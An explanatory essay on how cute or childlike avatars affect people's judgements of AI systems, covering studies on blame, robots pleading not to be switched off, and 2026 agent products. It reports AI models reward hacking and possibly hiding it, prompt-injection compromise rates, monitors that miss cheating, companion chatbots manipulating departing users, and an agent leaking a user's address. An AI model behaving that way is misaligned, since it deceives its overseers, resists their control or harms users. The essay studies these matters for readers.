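A little evidence supports a third explanation, that the cute avatar seemed less serious. Students rated it 3.29 out of 7 for seriousness, against 3.96 for the other avatar, and those who found an avatar more serious thought it more likely to act. But the difference in seriousness accounts for only about 1 point of the 9-point gap, and the uncertainty range for that estimate just reaches zero. Age is another possible explanation. Students may have thought that a younger decision-maker would be less willing to take charge, but Zhang and Liu didn't ask how old the decision-makers seemed.

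Better dilemmas could separate these readings. Zhang and Liu recommend the CNI model, named after consequences, norms and inaction. Researchers who use it vary the dilemmas so that a moral rule sometimes forbids acting and sometimes demands it. For instance, the avatar might have to press a button to stop a harmful operation already under way. People who think a childlike avatar is harmless should expect it to press the button, while people who think it is passive should expect it to do nothing, whether the rule forbids acting or demands it.

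The difference would matter to anyone supervising an AI system. A nurse who thinks a childlike monitoring system is passive might check on her patients more often, because she doesn't expect it to raise the alarm, while a nurse who thinks it is harmless might check less often.

### How far the avatar result can be trusted

The experiment compared two avatars, so differences other than cuteness could have contributed to the result. For example, students also found the less cute avatar colder. Nobody made a prediction about the AI without a picture, so it isn't clear whether the cute avatar lowered people's estimates or the colder one raised them.

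Students rated how cute, serious and cold the avatar seemed before predicting what it would do, and this order may also have enlarged the effect. People rarely make such ratings before deciding whether to let a phone assistant send an email.

Zhang and Liu also didn't check whether students saw the avatar as an AI acting on its own, as an assistant, or as the public face of a human operator. Some students may have found it absurd that a cartoon could make such a decision and given an answer anyway. The weak influence of students' own choices is some evidence that they saw the AI as different from a person, but we can't infer from it whether they thought the AI was autonomous.

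The result also has the usual limits. The participants were students with an average age of about 21, two thirds of them women, and they looked at a still picture and read one hypothetical dilemma. A prediction is closer to a belief about intentions than a cuteness rating is, but it is still only an answer on a questionnaire. The result is worth taking seriously because a name, a face and a drawing all shifted predictions in the same direction.

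*Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) describes an experiment by Malle and colleagues in which people expected a robot without childlike features to sacrifice one person to save four, and judged humans less severely than the robot for not doing so. If people already expect machines to calculate like this, a cute avatar may partly offset that expectation. In Zhang and Liu's data, the estimate for the less cute avatar (71.8) was slightly above those for the plain name and the mature face, and the estimate for the cute avatar was well below them. These figures come from separate experiments, so the comparison is rough.

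### Suspicion of machines that look wrong

Appearance can also make people expect worse behaviour. Laakasuo (2023), in *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited*, showed 624 people a photograph of a human or one of four robots and asked how moral it looked before they knew anything else about it. People rated the human as the most moral and an extremely human-like android, which they also found the creepiest, as the least moral.

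Participants then read about dilemmas in which the agent either killed someone for the greater good or refused to. They found the killing slightly more acceptable when the human or an ordinary-looking robot did it than when a creepy robot did, but they approved more of refusals by creepy robots. Laakasuo also subtracted people's ratings of each decision from their first impression of the agent. The android was the only agent whose decision to kill neither surprised nor disappointed them, apparently because they had expected no better of it.

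Several of these differences only just reached statistical significance, and Laakasuo says that other groups need to repeat the study. In a second experiment, 221 visitors to a Finnish library saw computer-generated faces, ranging from human to robotic, instead of photographs. The type of face made no difference to how moral they thought the decisions were. Laakasuo suspects that only photorealistic figures have the effect. If so, a cartoon avatar would avoid this kind of suspicion.

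What people are told about a machine can matter as much as how it looks. Laakasuo describes an experiment in which people saw a very human-like robot as a threat only when they heard that it outperformed humans. In another, robots seemed more threatening when a narrator described them as making their own decisions rather than following instructions. An avatar doesn't show how capable a system is or how independently it acts. A user looking at a plush creature on a screen can't tell whether the system behind it answers one question at a time or works by itself overnight.

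### Blame when a machine does harm

There seems to be very little direct research on whether people blame a childlike machine less than an adult-looking one. Studies on related questions have mixed results.

Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* summarises experiments by the researcher Joo on real-life kinds of wrongdoing involving AI. In some of them, Joo encouraged people to see a mind in the AI by giving it a name, an age, a height and a hobby. People blamed the AI considerably more when they thought its mind was more human-like. They also gave the company less blame when they had to divide the blame between the parties, but just as much as before when they rated each party separately. Dividing the blame more or less forces this reduction, because blame given to the AI has to come from another party's share.

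Joo's work is about human-likeness, and according to moral typecasting, people would blame a childlike machine less. Researchers could test this with a small change to the design, making the AI six years old in one version and forty in another while keeping its name and hobby the same.

Other findings suggest that appearance won't matter much once people know what a machine did. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) found that people blamed whoever broke a norm, regardless of whether it was a human or a machine. If that difference doesn't affect blame, the difference between a cartoon child and a cartoon adult may not either. According to *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, people also tend to judge humans by their intentions and machines by outcomes. Seeming innocent mostly helps against an accusation of bad intent, so it would protect a machine less than it protects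 a babyfaced defendant in court.

People may give an agent the benefit of the doubt, whatever it looks like, when they don't know what it was thinking. In *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots*, researchers removed descriptions of mental states from stories about a human and a humanoid robot, and people saw good consequences as more intentional than bad ones for both agents. The researchers suggest that people fall back on charitable explanations when a story contains no explicit sign of guilt. A childlike face might strengthen this tendency but wouldn't create it.

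People could also blame a childlike machine more if they feel let down by it. In Laakasuo's study, people had thought the human was the most moral agent, and they were most disappointed when the human killed someone. A childlike assistant that empties a user's bank account might cause a similar shock. The experiments on cute chatbots found that people forgave small service failures, but this tells us little about how they would react to such a serious one.

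### Whether looks should change the estimate

The students' average estimate was equivalent to odds of about 2.5 to 1 that the AI would divert the trolley when it had the less cute avatar, and about 1.7 to 1, a third lower, when it had the cute one. The lower estimate would be reasonable if cute avatars were less common among AI systems that would divert a trolley than among those that wouldn't, but nothing in the experiment gave students reason to think so.

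The correct adjustment comes from Bayes' rule, which also lay behind the earlier calculation about babyfaced people. Take a hypothetical user who thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain system would act harmfully, and who then sees that it has a childlike avatar. Let *h* be the share of harmful systems with such avatars and *s* the share of safe systems with them. The user's new probability should be

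0.10 × *h* / (0.10 × *h* + 0.90 × *s*).

All the numbers in this table are invented.

| How makers choose | *h* | *s* | Chance that the system is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without regard to behaviour | 30% | 30% | 10% |
| Harmful systems get childlike avatars more often | 60% | 30% | 18% |
| Safe systems get childlike avatars more often | 30% | 60% | 5% |

The 18% in the second row is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.27). By the same reasoning, a system with an ordinary avatar would drop to about 6%.

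The first row is probably the best starting point. For the second row to be true, makers of harmful systems would need a reason to prefer childlike avatars, such as to disarm suspicion. But most companies don't set out to build a harmful system, and they can't choose an avatar to hide a fault they haven't discovered. To find the real shares, someone would have to record the avatars of many products and test how the systems behave.

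People may lower their guard even when an avatar has nothing to do with the danger. Zhang and Liu mention a university whistleblowing system in which cute avatars made students less afraid of retaliation and more willing to report misconduct. More reporting may well be good, but the avatars couldn't stop people at the university from retaliating. The students' safety depended on the university's rules and on who could read their reports.

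### Differences in behaviour that an avatar doesn't reveal

Current AI models behave very differently from one another, and testers can measure some of the differences. In December 2026, the AI security startup Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public comparison of leading models. One of its tests covers reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score by exploiting a loophole instead of doing the task. For example, a programming model might alter the test its code is supposed to pass.

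According to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, cheating rates across 25 scenarios ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1% of runs, and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. The highest rate is almost 80 times the lowest, whereas the childlike avatar in the second row of the invented example less than doubled the user's estimate.

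A company could put the same cartoon child in front of any of these models. A user would learn far more from the model's name than from the face, though many products don't display the name prominently.

Low rates still matter for a system that works all day. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's warning that agents meet such opportunities many times a day. If a model cheats at 0.8% of opportunities, and each one is independent of the others, the chance that it cheats at least once in 100 is

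1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 55%.

At a rate of 4.1%, the figure is over 98%. These numbers show how small rates add up, but they don't predict what will happen in an office, because ordinary work probably offers fewer temptations than scenarios that testers designed to contain them.

There is also no single scale from safe to dangerous on which a face could place a system. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* also reports results on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Within 15 attacks, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Google had the best result on this test and the worst on another, with different models.

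The numbers also depend on the tasks. On CheatBench, a separate test by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Claude Opus 5.5 had an 11% probability of cheating, more than twice Gray Swan's figure. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that this was still the lowest probability on that test, and that Grok had the highest at 78%.

Even specialists with full records of what a model did can miss cheating. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses a language model to read every step of a test and flag any that break the rules. It treats its counts as minimums because this monitor may miss some cases. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that training may also inadvertently teach models to hide their cheating.

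Instructions can also change a model's behaviour. Mazeika said that an instruction such as "Do your own work" can sometimes curb cheating. Companies usually put such instructions where users can't see them, so two products with the same model and avatar could still behave differently.

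## Experiments in which a machine appeals for sympathy

People who find an AI system misbehaving can usually switch it off, but they may find this harder if the machine seems to mind. Researchers have tested this by asking people to switch off, overrule or shake robots that beg, protest or cry. Most of these experiments predate today's chatbots, and in several an experimenter secretly controlled the robot from another room.

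### Robots that ask to stay on

In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2007), people played the code-breaking game Mastermind for eight minutes with iCat, a 38-centimetre robot with ears and movable eyebrows. iCat gave either good or bad advice, and was either polite or pushy about it. Participants had read that switching it off would erase its memory and personality forever. When the experimenter told them by walkie-talkie to switch it off, iCat begged to stay on, and its speech slowed as they turned the dial.

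All 38 people in the final sample switched iCat off. Those whose iCat had been polite and given good advice took 34.5 seconds on average, while those whose iCat had been pushy and given bad advice took 11.8 seconds. The slower group had only eight people, and their times had a standard deviation of 23.1 seconds, so the standard error of their average (roughly how far off it is likely to be by chance) is 23.1 / √8 ≈ 8 seconds. iCat begged in every version, so the experiment didn't measure the effect of begging.

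Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot’s social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching*, added a silent comparison group. Their 85 participants, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes planning a week and answering questions with Nao, a small humanoid robot. The experimenter then told them over a loudspeaker that they could switch it off if they liked. For 43 of them, Nao pleaded with them not to, saying it was scared that the light would not come back. Thirteen of these 43 left it on, compared with one of the 42 whose robot stayed silent. The difference, with its 95% margin of error, is

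0.278 ± 1.96 × √(0.302 × 0.698 / 43 + 0.024 × 0.976 / 42) ≈ 0.28 ± 0.14.

So the plea almost certainly had an effect, but it could have stopped anywhere from about 14% to 42% of people.

Horstmann and colleagues also varied how Nao talked before the plea. With half of the participants it only recorded their answers, and with the others it joked and said it was looking forward to its birthday, with cake and many presents. The researchers wanted this version to be sociable, but it also sounds rather childlike. People liked it more, and those who liked it more felt more stress afterwards. But they were not significantly more likely to leave it on.

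*Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction* (Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi, 2024) tested whether people would disobey an order at a robot's request, which is harder than making a free choice in its favour. The researchers told 106 people at the start to turn a robot off when they had finished working with it. At the end the robot asked them not to, and 33% left it on. People were more likely to do so if they had positive attitudes towards robots or felt tense about the request. The study had no silent robot for comparison, but the figure is close to the 30% who left Nao on.

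Őrsi and colleagues also describe a 2019 experiment by Spatola, in which people who believed that mind and body are separate were more likely to turn off a protesting robot. People's beliefs about machines therefore seem to have some effect on how they treat them, contrary to the strictest version of the Computers Are Social Actors approach.

All 38 users switched iCat off despite its expressive, animal-like face, and it isn't obvious why. If a third of people would generally spare a pleading robot, the chance of this happening would be (2/3)³⁸, or less than one in a million. iCat's users may have complied because they heard the order again just before the plea. The experiments also differed in robot, country and decade.

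People can find a shutdown upsetting even when the machine has no face and makes no plea. Oberlender and Erel (2025), in *It was Tragic*, asked 40 students to sort screws beside an industrial robot arm that leaned in and nodded as if interested. The students then pressed its off switch, supposedly to stop it overheating. When the motors cut out all at once and the arm collapsed, 17 of 20 students described the shutdown in negative terms such as "dying". When the arm first folded up slowly, as if falling asleep, 3 of the other 20 described it negatively.

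The students who saw the arm fall asleep also rated it as more alive (*d* = 0.78) and more likeable (*d* = 0.63), so a machine can seem more alive and still be less upsetting to turn off. The study recorded how the students felt about the shutdown, not whether they would refuse to turn the arm off. The arm had also shown interest in all of them beforehand, and one that had sat still might have got less sympathy.

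### Protests in speech and in writing

In Briggs, McConnell and Scheutz's *When Robots Object*, the robot Nao finished a tower of red cans and expressed pride in it. Participants, who thought they were testing speech recognition, then ordered Nao to knock towers down. When they chose the red one, Nao objected that it had just built that tower. It said how hard it had worked at the second order, knelt and sobbed at the third, and gave in at the fourth.

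In the original version of this experiment, about half of the participants left the tower standing when Nao protested, and none did without a protest. The later version compared spoken protests with the same words on a laptop screen. Briggs and colleagues suggest that speech makes people slightly more hesitant, but fewer people spared the tower after a spoken protest (8 of 21) than after a written one (11 of 21). The difference is not significant, and groups of this size are too small to reliably detect a gap of less than about 43 percentage points.

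In earlier experiments in this series, protest worked about as well when the robot was a Roomba Create, a relative of the robot vacuum cleaner, as when it was the humanoid Nao. This suggests that people respond to a robot's objection even when it doesn't have a human-like body. Protest also worked when the robot that had to topple the tower was not the one that had built it. Participants gave up little by sparing the tower, though, because they had to knock down only one and two others were available.

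| Experiment | What the robot did | People who held back |
|---|---|---|
| Bartneck and colleagues | Begged to stay on | 0 of 38 |
| Horstmann and colleagues | Stayed silent | 1 of 42 (2%) |
| Horstmann and colleagues | Begged to stay on | 13 of 43 (30%) |
| Őrsi and colleagues | Asked to stay on, against an order | 33% of 106 |
| Briggs and colleagues | Protested aloud | 8 of 21 (38%) |
| Briggs and colleagues | Protested in writing | 11 of 21 (52%) |

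Written appeals also affect people who use AI companions. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) describes research on how companion chatbots reply when users say goodbye. The researchers sorted the manipulative replies into six kinds. In some, the chatbot pleaded that it needed the user, and in others it pressed the user with questions or ignored the goodbye. People stayed longer and exchanged more messages after each of the six kinds than after ordinary replies.

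Not all of this was sympathy. Some participants felt guilty, but others were angry or found the more aggressive replies creepy, and a person who stays to complain also sends more messages. Ending a chat is also a smaller step than shutting a system down. Still, the tactics used only words, so a chatbot can delay someone who is trying to leave without showing a sad face.

### Robots that people hurt

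In a 2013 study described in Scientific American's *Human Hearts Bleed for Abused Robots*, 40 volunteers watched clips of a dinosaur robot that cried and choked when a person abused it and purred when the person was affectionate. Viewers became physically agitated during the abuse and felt worse afterwards. The robot looked the same in both sets of clips, so its appearance can't explain the difference, although it may have made viewers more likely to pity the robot.

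Radboud University's *Can you feel sorry for a robot?* describes a later experiment in which the researcher Marieke Wieringa let people choose between doing a boring task and shaking a robot. The longer they shook it, the less of the task they had to do. Most people readily shook a silent robot but chose the boring task when the robot made pitiful sounds. This is better evidence of sympathy than a questionnaire, since people took on a boring task to spare the robot.

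Yet people often follow an experimenter's instructions even when they pity the machine. Horstmann and colleagues describe a repeat of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an experimenter urges a participant to give a "student" increasingly strong electric shocks. When the student was a robot, participants showed compassion for it, but all of them went up to the maximum of 450 volts, compared with 40% in the corresponding experiment with a human student.

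Participants also obeyed in Bartneck, Verbunt and colleagues' *To kill a mockingbird robot* (2007) when told to destroy a small robot with a hammer. All of them did, and most giggled or laughed as they struck. Those whose robot had behaved intelligently felt guilt and shame. *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally* describes a related experiment in which people were slower to hit a bug-shaped robot if they had first read a story about its preferences and experiences, even though the robot looked the same.

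Appearance does have some effect when people only watch. *Feeling with a robot* describes a study that used 30-second films of people shouting at or pushing robots. The robots ranged from a vacuum cleaner to an adult-sized android called Alice, and viewers felt sorrier for the more human-looking ones. This result concerns human-likeness and provides little evidence about childlikeness.

The review *Understanding the neural mechanisms of empathy toward robots to shape future applications* mentions an almost perfectly human android that people saw as less empathetic than a more machine-like robot. As worded, that is a judgement about the android's feelings for others. People could still have pitied it, so the result may not be the exception it appears to be.

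### Other reasons to hold back

People may leave a robot on without feeling sorry for it. Horstmann and colleagues asked the 14 participants who left Nao on why they had done so, and some gave more than one reason. Eight felt sorry for it and six didn't want to act against its will. Three said they had been free to choose, two wondered whether it would go on interacting, two were afraid of doing something wrong, and one was surprised.

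Surprise explains why people were slow to switch off the pleading Nao better than it explains why some refused. Among those who did switch it off, people who had met the businesslike version took 14.4 seconds on average, and people who had met the chatty one took 6.2. If sympathy caused the delay, people should have waited longer with the chatty robot, which was more likeable. More likely, people were puzzled when a machine that had never mentioned feelings suddenly said it was scared. The researchers started timing after the plea, so the extra seconds weren't spent listening to it. Bartneck and colleagues started timing from the order to switch the robot off, so their figures include the time it spent begging. Hesitation time is therefore a doubtful measure of sympathy.

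Fear of breaking the equipment can't explain much of the difference between Horstmann's groups, because the silent robot had the same button and only one person left it on. The experimenter had also shown everyone how the button worked. But the plea could have made people more nervous, since a robot that says it may never wake up sounds as though it might have a fault. Fear of causing damage is also a weak explanation for Wieringa's result, since shaking a silent robot is just as likely to damage it.

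Obedience to the request is much harder to rule out. Nao sounded frightened, but it also asked for something, and people often grant small requests without much feeling. When Briggs and colleagues asked people why they had spared the tower, 10 of the 11 in the written condition mentioned the robot's reluctance and only one mentioned its crying posture. In the spoken condition, four of the six who answered mentioned its emotional display. Őrsi and colleagues set the robot's request against a human's, which shows that the request had some influence, but not why. A useful comparison would be a robot that calmly asks to stay on so that it can finish an update.

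Participants may also have been playing along, treating the experiment as a game. Horstmann and colleagues tried to prevent this by saying that they were testing an algorithm and by not mentioning the choice until the end. They also said that the experimenter couldn't see or hear the session, but there were cameras in the room. In the experiment by Őrsi and colleagues, people who felt more tension were more likely to do as the robot asked, which suggests that they took the request seriously. However, they reported the tension afterwards and may have been justifying what they had done. Wieringa's participants seem less likely to have been playing along, because that would have meant doing a dull task.

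### What makes harm seem wrong

Robots in these experiments usually differ in several ways at once. *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (Ladak, Harris and Anthis, 2024) used a conjoint experiment to separate the effects of these differences. In this method, which comes from market research, people choose between descriptions whose features vary at random. Each of 1,163 American adults saw 13 pairs of artificial beings and said which it would be more morally wrong to harm. The study covered 11 features, and each person saw seven of them.

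The table gives the average increase in the chance that people would choose a being. It compares each type of body with no body, and having each other feature "to a great extent" with having it "not at all".

| Feature | Increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgements | 23.7 |
| Expresses emotions | 22.1 |
| Recognises emotions | 18.4 |
| Cooperates with humans | 17.6 |
| Human-like body | 15.9 |
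| Tries to avoid damage | 12.2 |
| Communicates in human language | 11.3 |
| Robot-like body | 6.6 |

A human-like body adds 15.9 points, but a robot-like body already adds 6.6, so the human look accounts for only 9.3. A machine that begs for its life both expresses emotion and tries to avoid damage, and if those effects add up, they come to about 34 points. On these figures, a machine's behavior matters considerably more than its appearance.

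The comparison may understate the effect of looks, because participants only read the words "human-like physical body", and a picture of a face might have moved them more. They also had to choose one being from each pair, so even someone who saw nothing wrong with harming either gave an answer. Many people may see nothing wrong with harming current systems. In Ladak, Loughnan and colleagues' *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), 975 people rated 26 entities and judged ChatGPT about as capable of pleasure and pain as a rock.

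Ladak, Harris and Anthis suggest that people find AI threatening and so reserve their moral concern for machines with good intentions. If they are right, a childlike avatar might attract moral concern by making a system seem harmless, even if it never showed emotion. They didn't test this, because they didn't vary how old the beings looked.

In a study by Nijssen and colleagues, summarised by Ladak and colleagues, people faced moral dilemmas in which they could sacrifice a robot. They were less willing to do so when the robot looked human rather than mechanical, and also when it was described as having emotions. In another study in the same summary, people thought it more wrong to harm a humanoid robot than an animal-like one. People might therefore be less reluctant to harm a plush creature on a screen than its cuteness would suggest.

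*Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025) comes closer to AI avatars because it used a video of a photorealistic talking figure made by an AI program. But participants were all told that the robots were physically and mentally indistinguishable from humans, so the study can't show how much of people's moral concern depends on the face.

### No comparison of a child with an adult

A plea can stop some people from switching off a machine, but none of these experiments compared a childlike machine with an adult-looking one, so they don't show whether a plea works better from a childlike machine. Bartneck and colleagues and Horstmann and colleagues each used a single robot body. Briggs and colleagues compared a humanoid with a vacuum-cleaner robot, and the studies of films and sacrifice varied human-likeness. In the caregiving experiment, people handled baby-like soft toys but did not have to act against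 them.

The missing experiment would give the same plea to a child avatar and an adult one, and include silent versions of both. It would need to be fairly large. Suppose that 30% of people spare the pleading adult and 45% spare the pleading child. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference, each pleading group would need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.45 × 0.55) / 0.15² ≈ 160 people,

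almost four times as many as heard Nao's plea. That is a lot of people to bring into a laboratory one at a time to meet a robot, but not many for an online study with an avatar.

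## AI products with human faces and childlike mascots

Developers have presented AI systems as children for more than twenty years, and in 2026 several large companies gave their assistants soft, toy-like characters.

### Chatbots and characters presented as children

Eugene Goostman was a chatbot whose programmers gave it the persona of a 13-year-old boy from Odesa, Ukraine. In June 2014 it took part in a Turing test that the University of Reading organised at the Royal Society in London. Judges exchanged text messages for five minutes with a hidden person and a hidden program, then said which was which. Eugene convinced 10 of the 30 judges that it was human, and the organisers announced that a computer had passed the test for the first time.

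Eugene's age helped to excuse his mistakes. Vladimir Veselov, one of the programmers, explained that a 13-year-old can claim to know anything but can't reasonably be expected to know everything. Judges could attribute wrong or evasive answers to the boy's youth, and odd grammar to English being his second language. Seeming less competent didn't count against the chatbot, because the judges only had to decide whether it was human.

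Eugene did this without a face, since the judges saw only text. The contest didn't include an adult version of Eugene, so nobody knows how many of the ten judges a 40-year-old persona would have fooled with the same mistakes.

Tong Tong is an animated little girl that the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) presented in January 2024. Her developers compared her abilities to those of a child of three or four. In demonstrations, she wiped up spilled milk and straightened a crooked picture in a virtual room without being told to. The developers measure the system's progress against a child's development, so her apparent age is meant to show viewers what the system can and can't do.

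Neuro-sama, an AI streamer drawn as an anime girl, has played games and chatted with viewers on Twitch since December 2022. A language model generates what she says. In January 2023, Twitch suspended the channel for two weeks for hateful conduct, after she made remarks that her appearance gave no reason to expect, including one casting doubt on the Holocaust.

Viewers often joke that Neuro-sama's creator, a programmer known as Vedal, is her father. There seems to be little research on whether viewers feel parental towards her. The joke is weak evidence that they do, even when thousands of people repeat it in a live chat, because people can enjoy pretending that a character has a family without wanting to look after her. Stronger evidence would be viewers giving up something to protect her, as people did when they took on a boring task to spare a whimpering robot.

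### The assistants of 2026

Eugene only had to keep up a conversation. The newer products are mostly agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), Muse can send email, book travel, fill out forms and negotiate on a user's behalf, and it keeps working after the user closes the app.

| Product | Introduced | What users see | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
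| Meta's Muse | 8 September 2026 | A furry creature called Jolly, unless they change it | Personal errands |
| OpenAI's Dots | 29 September 2026 | Fuzzy, brightly coloured characters | Office work and personal errands |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Live Avatar | 2026 | Realistic or cartoon-like speaking figures | Sales and customer service |
| Nuance Labs' Emma | 9 November 2026 | A realistic young woman | Conversation |

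Muse and Dots are childlike without being very human-like, while Emma is human-like without being childlike. Google offers companies a choice of styles.

Meta's launch announcement for Muse doesn't mention an avatar, although Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reported that users could create one from the start. Meta promoted Jolly about two weeks later at Connect, its annual conference. Users can also make video calls to the character, as Fear describes in *Meta's new AI avatar is making me feel infantilised*. At Connect, Meta also announced Muse Charm, a small device that hangs from a keychain and shows the user's avatar on a screen. Reports differ on whether the Charm is on sale yet. Two opinion pieces from November describe it as if it were, but ynet's *ניסיון לגרום לילדים להתמכר* gave December as the official launch date.

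OpenAI describes its agents, called dots, in much more adult terms than it draws them. In CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*, chief executive Sam Altman compares giving work to a dot with giving it to "a high agency engineer or a chief of staff". The picture with OpenAI's *Introducing dots* shows four plush toys. At launch, dots were available only on certain paid plans, including a Pro plan that starts at $100 a month. On 2 December, OpenAI announced in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* that they were available worldwide on the cheaper Plus plan.

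The day before the launch, according to CBS News, an OpenAI safety executive said the company would not release a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it was not good enough at staying within what users had authorised. Dots ran on the earlier GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI could have used the same plush toys with either model.

Engadget's *Google adds creepy avatars to Gemini 3.8 live's agents* reports that only business customers can use Google's avatars, either by picking a figure from a library or, with Google's approval, by making their own from reference images. Most other people will therefore probably encounter the avatars without choosing to. Google marks each avatar with SynthID, a watermark that software can detect. The watermark may help an investigator later, but people generally can't see such watermarks, so callers still depend on the company to tell them whether the face on the screen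 is real.

Emma has the most human-like face of the four. IBTimes UK's *AI Avatar 'Emma' Melts Down Into Screams and Laughter* says that Nuance Labs based the face and voice on the actress Courtney Goffney, and that the underlying model can listen and speak at the same time. In a widely shared video, a woman asked Emma to say the letter A 100 times. Emma's speech became garbled and then turned into something like screams and laughter. Nuance Labs hasn't confirmed the cause, but it acknowledges that Emma can interrupt people and that its gaze and lip movements sometimes look unnatural.

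Viewers found the contrast between the screaming and Emma's lifelike face unsettling, which fits the uncanny valley hypothesis. But screaming would be unsettling from almost any source. A fairer test would compare how disturbing people find the same garbled audio when it comes from Emma and when it comes from a plush toy. I'd guess they would find Emma more disturbing, but the difference might be small.

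### Jolly and the baby schema

Reporters have described Jolly in some detail, so it's possible to compare it with Lorenz's list.

| Feature on Lorenz's list | Jolly |
|---|---|
| Head large for the body | Hard to say, because the whole creature is egg-shaped |
| Large eyes | No, they are small, black and bead-like |
| Round, full cheeks | Yes, and they are pink |
| Soft body surface | Yes, it looks furry |
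| Clumsy movements | It blinks and waves, which needn't look clumsy |

Engadget's *Don't let the adorable AI agents fool you* calls Jolly fuzzy and egg-shaped. Exame's *'Peludos' e 'fofinhos'* (2026) mentions its plump body and pink cheeks, and TRT Haber's *Çok şirin, çok sevimli ve size dair tüm verileri bilmek istiyor* describes its eyes and upturned smile.

So Jolly only partly matches Lorenz's list, and it lacks large eyes, the feature that people most often associate with cuteness. Its small eyes may not matter much, since eye size made no clear difference in Hu's study and people cared for soft toys with no face. The smile isn't on the list, but Chen and Jia's ratings suggest that it may increase trust as much as babyish proportions do.

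According to Exame, xAI's Grok Bot looks plainer but has the eyes of a begging pet. Engadget wrote that the Dots in OpenAI's promotional video seemed to have no noses or mouths, though one had googly eyes and a bow tie and another looked like a cloud in a beret.

Berets and bow ties are whimsical rather than baby-like forms of cuteness. Muse has some of this whimsy too, since users can dress the avatar, and Mark Zuckerberg's wears a toga. Whimsical products seem to encourage indulgence, so dressing an assistant this way might change its effects on users when it can shop for them. Nobody seems to have tested this on an AI agent.

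Many users won't see Jolly for long. Engadget's reviewer replaced it with a cat that puts on headphones and types on a tiny laptop whenever it has a task. An animation like this can usefully show that the system is working, but not whether it is looking up a recipe or reading the user's bank statements.

Muse's personality comes from written instructions rather than from its avatar. Wallpaper*'s *Extended musings on Meta Muse* describes a text file called the "soul", which defines that personality and contains a reminder that the agent is a guest in someone's life.

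### Cuteness and permissions

An agent like Muse is only useful if people give it access to their accounts. In November 2026, De and Maddox, who study how companies talk about technology, argued that a cute design makes people give this access too easily. Their essay, *AI agents with friendly faces and adorable bodies can distract you*, which Samoa News reprinted, starts from the premise that cuteness makes unfamiliar technology comforting and surveillance seem less serious. They argue that people therefore confide more in a friendly character than in a plain tool, grant broader permissions and read less of the fine print, and that they find it harder to leave once they are attached to the character.

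Companies more or less agree with the first step. Mona Sarantakos, a vice president at Meta, said that the Muse team wanted people to feel comfortable rather than as if they were talking to a logo or a corporation, according to Báo Mới's *Đằng sau chiến lược 'đáng yêu hóa' trợ lý AI Muse*. A spokesperson for the AI company Manus told MarketWatch much the same about its big-eyed characters, as 聯合新聞網's *AI公司爭霸戰不再只拚效能 「可愛」是下一個致勝利器* reports. The start-up behind Pickle, an app with a floating purple animal, goes further. It promises in promotional material quoted by De and Maddox that people will share more with "something alive you grow attached to". This shows only what the company hopes will happen.

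The experiments support the argument unevenly. People find cute robots less threatening, but there is much less evidence that they act on this impression when something is at stake. In one experiment, cuteness didn't make people more willing to use practical services, which would include handling email and invoices. De and Maddox say research shows people grant friendly agents more access, but an agent can be friendly without a face, for example by writing warmly.

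The argument is worth taking seriously even if an avatar's charm fades quickly, because people often decide what an agent may do when they first set it up, when its appearance probably matters most. A user could tire of Jolly within a week but leave its permissions unchanged for years.

Matt Robb, who makes videos about technology, asked Muse to sell some things on Facebook Marketplace, and it sent his home address to strangers. De and Maddox cite the case as an example of an agent acting without its user's knowledge. According to Engadget's fuller account, Muse had drafted a message containing the pickup address, and Robb had chosen "allow always" instead of "allow one time". He expected Muse to ask again, but it sent the message to everyone who made an offer.

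Meta's announcement says that Muse checks with people before sensitive actions such as sending an email, and that they can see a full record of what it has done. The Robb case shows that one click can remove much of the protection the checks provide, and the record helps only after the address has gone out. Engadget concludes that the cute avatar didn't cause such mishaps. That is probably right about this mistake, since the wording of the two options would confuse people with any avatar. A toy-like character may still make people more inclined to click "always", but a single case isn't enough to tell.

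Another case is harder to interpret. The columnist Jason Aten found that Muse's Mac app had read his text messages, though he was certain he had refused it access. A Meta executive replied that users have to opt in. Aten answered that even if he had clicked the wrong thing, a well-designed product wouldn't surprise people this way.

In The Korea Times' *Cute faces like Muse Charm are a Trojan horse for exploitative AI* (2026), a lawyer who represents victims of stalking and online abuse raises a different problem. Private messages involve at least two people, and only one of them decides whether to connect the account. If a cute avatar does make users less careful, some of the harm falls on the other person, who may never have seen it. Clearer warnings on the user's screen wouldn't help that person much.

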